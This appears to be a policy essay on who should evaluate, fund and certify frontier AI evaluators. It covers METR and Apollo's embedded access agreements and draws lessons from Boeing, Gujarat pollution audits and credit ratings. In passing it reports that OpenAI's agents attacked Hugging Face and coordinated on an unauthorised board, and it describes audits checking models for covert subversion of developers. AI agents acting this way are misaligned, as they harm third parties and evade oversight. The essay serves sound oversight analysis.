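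Power can still be concentrated when private organizations run the evaluations. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, placed staff inside Anthropic, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. If METR has a blind spot, its assessments of both companies may share it. To spread power, a government would need several competent evaluators and a rule that stops any one of them from doing most of the important work.

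### Secrets that belong to the state

Secrecy is the strongest reason for a public institute to build classified weapons tests and for government to run them. A private evaluator without clearance could not even write the marking scheme for a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

The government can keep control of secret information while private evaluators run the test. Private contractors manage the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and their cleared staff work with some of the most closely guarded information in the country. A cleared private evaluator could work under a similar arrangement. The government would still decide who gets clearance, own the test and hold the results.

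The two sides can also divide the work so that they need to share less secret information. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, did this when they built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency's experts wrote a list of warning signs that they could share outside classified channels. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and train the filter. In August 2025, it reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early testing.

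This method works better for a filter than for a verdict on whether a model is safe. If NNSA tells the public that a model is safe, nobody without clearance can check the reasons. So for this small group of tests, the best second opinion comes from another cleared team, preferably from a different agency or an allied government.

### Voluntary agreements and the choice of Scale AI

The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic set up an early mixed arrangement in which the developers provide access to their models, government staff test them, and the two sides discuss how to reduce the risks. Participation is voluntary, so the institute can learn a great deal from a cooperative developer but cannot compel one that loses interest to take part.

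In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two would write the criteria together, and Scale would run the tests, which would cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could have its model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with the institute or its counterparts abroad.

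When it announced the agreement, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise need to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and would probably still not meet demand. The argument is reasonable for routine tests of ordinary skills, but it comes from the firm that got the work, and Britain had already built the kind of institute that Scale was advising governments to do without.

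The freedom to withhold results is a bigger problem. Suppose ten developers each use the service to test a model, and three of the models do badly. If only the other seven developers share their results, the institute sees no failures. It would do better to require developers to share every result with it in confidence, even if the public saw only some of them.

In June 2025 the government renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its emphasis towards national security and competition. The same month Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A developer now owned nearly half of the firm that the government had picked to test developers' models. Scale could still have tested mathematics honestly, but a rival of Meta would have had good reason to refuse to give it an unreleased model. A public body that authorises a private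 evaluator therefore needs a clause that ends or at least reopens the authorisation when the evaluator's ownership changes.

### The European Union's power to compel

The European Union has the legal authority that the American institute lacks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied with the law. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

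The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

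To prepare, the Commission put technical assistance out to tender in 2025 for about €9 million. Five of the six lots each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. The sixth was for software to evaluate agents. The lots averaged about €1.5 million, which would pay for a small specialist team but not for one that could match the developers' own testing departments.

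This arrangement makes good use of private skills. The Commission decides when to investigate, and the experts answer to the Commission, not to the developer. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission can bring them in fast enough. A legal power to demand access is of little use in a three-week test if the first two weeks are spent choosing experts and checking them for conflicts of interest.

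### METR's six days on the Hugging Face attack

American developers have instead let private evaluators into their own offices. OpenAI tried this under pressure in the summer of 2026, when it allowed outsiders to examine its records of the Hugging Face attack.

Two METR employees and one researcher from another non-profit did the work. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's report, published in late August, described about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. If all three had worked on site for all six days, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day to read them all.

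Instead, they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The inquiry still showed the public the scale of the attack, which people could otherwise have learned only from OpenAI. But the short time on site affected the method, and the findings may contain errors that neither the agents nor the researchers caught.

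### The embedded evaluator agreements

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. Negotiations were difficult because information a company regards as a trade secret may also be the best evidence of a model's risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies at first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

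Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds details of Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the statements of OpenAI and its assessors at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes what OpenAI may withhold from Apollo. The main clauses compare as follows.

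| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees, with company hardware and office space | Six Apollo employees for four months | METR plans two assessments, the first of a single training run |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Code, data, training results and saved versions of models that bear on four agreed claims | METR gets records and saved models from the run; Transluce gets approved models and documents; Goodfire analyses the inside of models |
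| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | METR's scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | Transluce may speak only to approved researchers |
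| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have their own terms |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees reveal | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

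Apollo's scope is narrow, covering four claims about subversion (models covertly working against the developer's intentions). It will check whether training rewarded models for subversion, whether hard tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. If Apollo notices something alarming about, say, the security of the model's files, it has no agreed right to investigate.

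METR has more freedom in its part of the OpenAI programme, where it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. It will study misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

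Evaluators are funded in different ways. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. Developers do give it access and tokens, the units they use to meter use of their models, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could lose these if it offended a developer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks much like contract work, which seems fair, since it will help OpenAI's staff debug training runs. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

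Anthropic's terms also vary across three tiers, and its agreement with METR belongs to the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI look closest to Anthropic's middle tier, so comparing the two companies only by their most or least generous agreements would be misleading.

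### What an evaluator may publish

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This restriction guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep an accurate, embarrassing remark out of the report.

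Redaction can leave the public with a conclusion and little evidence for it. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its estimate a week later. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to Infobae, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

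McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because he says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. These are serious concerns, and a public evaluator would face them too. A second cleared evaluator could see the full evidence and report whether it supports the published conclusion, giving readers some assurance without making the sensitive details public.

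Even with these limits, METR has published findings unfavourable to a developer. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating the company's own research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November METR found that Anthropic's public report from August had, overall, understated how fast its progress was accelerating. A private evaluator can evidently criticise a company that gives it access. It is harder to say whether it would do so if the company were also its main source of income, and that question belongs in the discussion of who pays.

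### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

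More importantly, she points out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears the company's reaction is unlikely to approach an evaluator on those terms, so the evaluator may never learn which document to ask for.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. It also reports that METR asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was narrower than METR's proposal.

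OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important to the claims under review.

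This is a reasonable defence of the November agreements as a pilot, but it doesn't show that they keep Altman's promise. Approved contacts and agreed claims are normal in a consultancy contract, whereas an employee can usually just ask a colleague. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, noticed that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House document in its announcement, but not Altman's stronger pledge.

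Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for competitors, though it says it will generally try to share it when a risk justifies doing so. In return for access, METR has had to separate the embedded team from its colleagues, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets but prevents the team from asking those colleagues for help.

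Six people may be too few. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures built up over decades. Six evaluators with employee-level access would also each receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up. Unlike Anthropic's evaluators, bank examiners have legal authority, and the bank cannot make them leave.

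### The October dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals are directly relevant to embedded evaluation because two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he insisted that "talking to METR was my job" and said he suspected the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The three researchers also wrote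 to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the firings. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a thorough investigation that found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify what the researchers had done, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

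Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it won't release, and the researchers may have been honest about what they knew of the reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni expressed fear that OpenAI would use the affair to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR some six weeks later.

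Whoever is right, the dispute discourages OpenAI employees from talking to evaluators. They now know that the company's main contact with an outside investigator lost his job and says his dealings with the investigator were the reason. Future agreements should state in writing what employees may tell evaluators and who decides whether someone has overstepped. NDTV reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written rule would make those interviews safer for employees and make it easier for OpenAI to show that a leak was genuine.

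### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Aviation has gone further than AI in letting a company's own employees do official work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of aircraft in the United States, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so the law lets it delegate. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, selected Boeing employees examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. The FAA decides which matters to delegate, supervises their work and approves the aircraft.

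The system failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised these employees had about 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 of them.

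The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

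These findings do not prove that delegation is a mistake. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended it in January 2020, arguing that the FAA could not match the industry's technical knowledge by hiring alone. The FAA had also delegated for decades while flying became much safer. But with the MAX, it did not know enough itself to recognise that this piece of software deserved a closer look.

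Congress kept delegation but changed the terms at the end of 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it. Managers who interfere with those employees face penalties, and the employees can contact FAA advisers directly. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate its review of a new critical feature until it has checked the main assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX before delivery.

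In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation still left room for retaliation against the representatives, particularly over their pay and their ranking for layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final inspections in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors could compare the results.

Embedded AI evaluators have one advantage over Boeing's representatives, because they work for an organisation other than the developer, but they have no regulator behind them when a developer withholds a document or ends the arrangement. The 2020 rule on new critical features would transfer well to AI. Private evaluators could run the familiar tests, while a public institute kept enough of its own specialists to examine any capability that nobody had seen before. CAISI, at its present size, would struggle to do this for several developers at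 once.

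## Who should pay evaluators and choose them

People who call an evaluator independent may be referring to who funds it, who chooses it, or who can end the relationship. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not another. METR's *Featured Research* lists the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack among the assessments for which METR refuses payment. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. Because the investigators worked on its premises, OpenAI could also have stopped the inquiry by denying them entry.

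British financial regulation works the opposite way. A bank may have to pay for a review by a firm that the regulator picked, and it cannot dismiss the reviewer for finding problems. Payment does much less harm to independence when the payer can neither choose the evaluator nor dismiss it, although debates about independence focus mostly on payment.

### How evaluators are paid now

Developers pay some evaluators directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consultancy Accenture as an example. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so an unwelcome finding could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

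METR's donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives METR's share as about $17 million. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. It now has commitments of about $71 million, nearly five times the total it requested. But the money may have to last several years, and METR has taken on far more work since it made the request.

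METR has also become stricter about its donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes also pointed out that fundraising limits whom METR can hire, because AI companies pay so much.

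Public bodies pay for a little of this work. The AI Security Institute is among METR's donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Donors also fund work that one might expect the European Union to pay for in full. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $500,000 grant to the non-profit FAR.AI for manipulation tests that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's consortium. If donors lost interest, the office might lose some of these tests but would still have the same legal duty.

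Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, depends heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch's *Support us* page lists $8.5 million from the foundation in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. An evaluator can therefore avoid developers' money and still have a financial tie to one of them, though this tie is not evidence that Moskovitz influences Epoch's findings.

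OpenAI paid for the original set of problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's role until December 2024, about when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch held back some problems to check OpenAI's results, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the rest. Still, readers of the score lacked information about OpenAI's role that they needed to judge it.

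### The case against the developer-pays model

In the developer-pays model, the developer under assessment chooses and pays its own evaluator. The case against it runs as follows:

- A developer gains from a favourable public report.
- It can choose its evaluator, and choose a different one next time.
- The evaluator wants to be hired again.
- Readers cannot easily tell a lenient report from an accurate one.
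- Evaluators therefore gain from leniency, and lenient evaluators take business from strict ones.

A company about to release a model to millions of people has good reason to learn about its flaws first, and there is nothing wrong with paying a consultant to find them. A conflict of interest arises when the company also shows the consultant's report to the public or a regulator as evidence that the model is safe.

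Developers usually choose their evaluators. A law that requires evaluation but leaves them this choice could worsen the problem, because a company that sees no value in an evaluation will look for the quickest and cheapest pass. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so its rules on who chooses the auditor will matter.

Evaluators want repeat business most when they have few possible clients. A commercial evaluator of advanced AI has only a handful, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income. This can affect the work even if no one is corrupt. For example, an evaluator that has spent four days failing to break a model's safeguards must decide whether to ask for a fifth, and a report of no findings looks much the same whether or not the search was thorough.

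Readers have particular trouble judging AI evaluation reports because developers redact the evidence and the worst harms may take years to appear or never appear. This is good reason to expect pressure on evaluators to be lenient, but how strongly they respond to it is an empirical question.

### Shopping for a pass

If each evaluator wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in five, a developer that is allowed to try three evaluators and publish only the best result has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass for such a model. The table compares this rule with others, assuming that each evaluator also wrongly fails a safe model one time in five.

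| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 99% |
| Two of three | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 1% | 51% |

The same three evaluators can therefore make the system much worse or much better than one evaluator would, depending on what happens to the unfavourable results. Requiring all three to agree is very strict, but it would hold back about half of the safe models.

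These figures assume that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, but evaluators who share test sets and methods will often miss the same danger. If they always made the same mistakes, a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time under every rule, however many evaluators tested it.

The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't know which evaluators are lenient. If one evaluator passes dangerous models 60% of the time and the other two never do, the average is still 20%. But a developer that knows this will choose the lenient one and get a dangerous model passed 60% of the time. Assigning evaluators at random brings the figure back to 20%.

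A cheaper remedy is to make developers register each evaluation before it starts and disclose every result. A developer could still hire three evaluators, but if two failed its model and one passed it, readers would see all three results. But this rule wouldn't stop a developer from hiring only the evaluator it knows to be lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own private auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories due for audits to a reformed system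 and left the others under the usual one.

The reform made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and measured the same chimneys and pipes again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more.

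Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, while true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but according to the re-checks, 59% did. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit.

In independent measurements taken after the experiment, pollution was also about 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system than at the others. The reductions were mainly at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could order a factory to close.

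Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully where the reform had changed their incentives and went on misreporting where it hadn't, which makes it hard to blame the misreporting on a few dishonest firms.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Random assignment may have caused most of the improvement or almost none of it. Auditors might have become honest merely because somebody was checking their work, or because the higher fee covered the cost of an honest audit. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same result.

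Re-checks work for AI evaluations when a second team can repeat a test on the same version of the model, as with a set of cyber tasks, but they work badly for judgements such as whether a company's safeguards would survive a determined insider. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, enough to show readings bunching under a limit, while there are far too few advanced models to reveal such a pattern in their scores. The drop in pollution depended on a regulator that could act on the reports, so more honest AI evaluations might change nothing if nobody had to respond to them.

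Gujarat's auditors probably faced cruder commercial pressure than METR or Apollo Research, whose staff often chose the work because they worry about AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much today's evaluators soften their findings, but better evidence of what could happen once the law requires evaluation and many ordinary firms compete to provide it.

### Credit ratings and the limits of reputation

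Before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid government-recognised rating agencies such as Moody's to grade their safety. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's graded AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

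Payment was only part of the problem. The agencies' models gave little weight to a possible nationwide fall in house prices, so an honest agency using the same model would also have been wrong. An earlier change in the market gives clearer evidence about the effect of payment. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds, while Moody's already charged the companies. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during this period. When Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, its ratings rose to match. The increase was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring high fees.

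Defenders of private evaluation reply that evaluators depend on their reputation. An agency that sells worthless grades should lose its value to the banks too, because investors will stop believing it. This argument has some force, since ratings of ordinary company bonds remained useful for decades after 1974. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron's fraud came to light in 2001.

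But reputation works only if mistakes surface soon enough to hurt the people who made them. Investors knew company bonds well but had much less experience with the new mortgage securities, and a few banks brought the rating agencies much of that business. Evaluators of advanced AI also assess a new product for a few large customers. Penalties can be small as well. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left.

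An evaluator's incentives also depend on its audience. Scholl argues that some of a developer's customers may prefer a lenient evaluator because they want a more useful product and much of the risk falls on other people. METR's reputation with its donors gives it a reason to be strict, because they want to hear about dangers. This could bias METR towards alarm, although its cautious treatment of the speed estimates from Anthropic's staff is some evidence against that.

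### Companies that pay but do not choose

Several regulators already charge companies for scrutiny without letting them choose who does it. *Key Institutional Considerations* uses the three in this table as models for AI oversight.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the reviewer | Weak point for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | The board | It checks the auditors, whom companies still hire |
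| US drug reviews | Drug companies, through fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA, which uses its own staff | The companies run the trials under review |
| Skilled-person reviews by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | The FCA, or the firm at the FCA's direction | Somebody must define when a review is justified |

The PCAOB is a less radical precedent than it may appear, because its fees pay for inspecting auditors' work, and listed companies still pay their own auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. A committee of the company's directors now chooses the auditor instead of the managers. The 2002 law also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen had earned more from Enron for consulting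 and other services than for the audit.

Drug companies pay fees for FDA review but don't choose their reviewer, and the fees made reviews faster. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a drug with clinical data, whatever the FDA decided. In return, the FDA works to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry every five years, when the law comes up for renewal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even so, an AI law that let developers negotiate how long their evaluations last would give back some of the influence they lost by not choosing their evaluator.

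Skilled-person reviews are the closest match to the case of the developer with an alarming cyber result and three weeks to check it. The FCA keeps a panel of firms it has already vetted for particular subjects, so a review can start without a long search. The FCA sets the questions and receives the report. An AI regulator could do the same if it had the power to make the developer pay and cooperate.

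Where no law compels payment, the funder can still stop funding the work. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts. Meta cannot dismiss a troublesome member without the consent of separate trustees. But the board depends on Meta to refill the trust, which Meta can decline to do.

### A compulsory pooled fund

A pooled fund takes money from several developers and then chooses and pays the evaluators itself. Tech Policy Press published a voluntary version in 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million by the plan's estimate. A single $50 million contribution would cover METR's 2026 funding request three times over. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would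 run it. Evaluators would have to rotate away from a company after a set period. But a developer that disliked its evaluations could stop contributing.

*Key Institutional Considerations* would make payment compulsory and in advance. A designation and oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified. Inside it, a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the work, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a seat. The fee would rise with the size of the company and the complexity of the evaluation. The administrator would keep five accounts:

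- Core verification, for the planned evaluations.
- A protected reserve, for repeat tests, incidents and retesting. Documented triggers would release the money, and neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.
- Shared methods and new entrants, for grants towards reusable tests, training and checks of evaluators' skills.
- Public reporting, for publishing combined findings.
- Administration and oversight, including appeals and financial audits.

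Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. An independent committee would rule out bids that were technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not name a replacement.

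Evaluators would receive their fees in stages, as they collected the data and delivered the evidence and report. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures could tempt them to inflate trivial ones. The administrator could pay them without seeing the findings. These rules are sensible, but nobody has yet tried the design on AI, and some of the people behind the paper do work for evaluation organisations that could receive money from such a fund.

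### Slow, badly matched or captured

Competitive bidding could use up all the time available for a three-week test, as with the European Commission's search for outside experts. The administrator would need a panel like the FCA's, with contracts, prices and conflict-of-interest checks settled in advance. It could then pay for an urgent test from the reserve.

Poor matching is harder to fix. Random assignment suited Gujarat because most licensed auditors could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can thoroughly test an advanced model's cyber abilities. If there are three, and one has a conflict of interest while another is busy, only one can be assigned. For such work the fund would have to choose evaluators by skill and rely on re-checks to keep them honest. Random assignment makes more sense for routine tests that many evaluators can run.

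Scholl raises a different problem with random assignment. Advocates of private evaluators expect competition to improve the science, but an evaluator that gets its work by lottery has no reason to do better work than its competitors. Congress faced a similar choice about credit rating agencies after the financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate new securities, but the final law called only for a study, and the SEC never introduced the scheme. A fund can preserve competition by giving more work to evaluators with more accurate records. Gujarat's second-year bonuses similarly rewarded accuracy.

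Developers or politicians could also gain influence over the fund. Developers would lobby over the fees, and a government could appoint friends to the committee. If the fund became the only large customer, evaluators would have as much reason to please it as they once had to please developers. Housing the fund inside the body that designates evaluators would increase the danger, because whoever controlled that body could threaten both an evaluator's licence and its income. Two separate institutions would be safer, and donations should continue so that critics of the fund have another source of income.

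A government that isn't ready to build all this could start with the reserve. Developers would still choose and pay for the first evaluation, while a small compulsory fee would pay for a second team, chosen by the fund, to repeat a random sample. Leniency stops being worthwhile when the evaluator's expected loss (the chance of a re-check, times the chance that it exposes the leniency, times the loss if exposed) exceeds the gain. If the fund re-checks one evaluation in five and those re-checks expose leniency four times out of five, the loss must be more than about six times the gain. Losing the right to do such work would often be a loss that large. If re-checks exposed leniency only one time in five, the loss would have to be more than 25 times the gain, and the fund would do better to spend first on tests that a second team can repeat.

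## Who should certify evaluators

A fund that assigns evaluators needs a list of those fit for the work, and somebody has to decide who goes on it. Vetting evaluators' skills, security and financial ties in advance also saves time, which matters if a developer has only three weeks to check an alarming result. *Key Institutional Considerations* found that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, although lawmakers in several US states and in Congress are already writing laws that depend on them.

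### What a certifier can check today

A certifier can check an evaluator's competence by reading its past reports, examining its staff's qualifications and watching them work. The certifier should approve the evaluator only for named kinds of work. In an example from *Key Institutional Considerations*, an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess AI systems' hacking ability. An evaluator that lacks a skill could bring in a specialist, as long as one organisation is responsible for the whole job.

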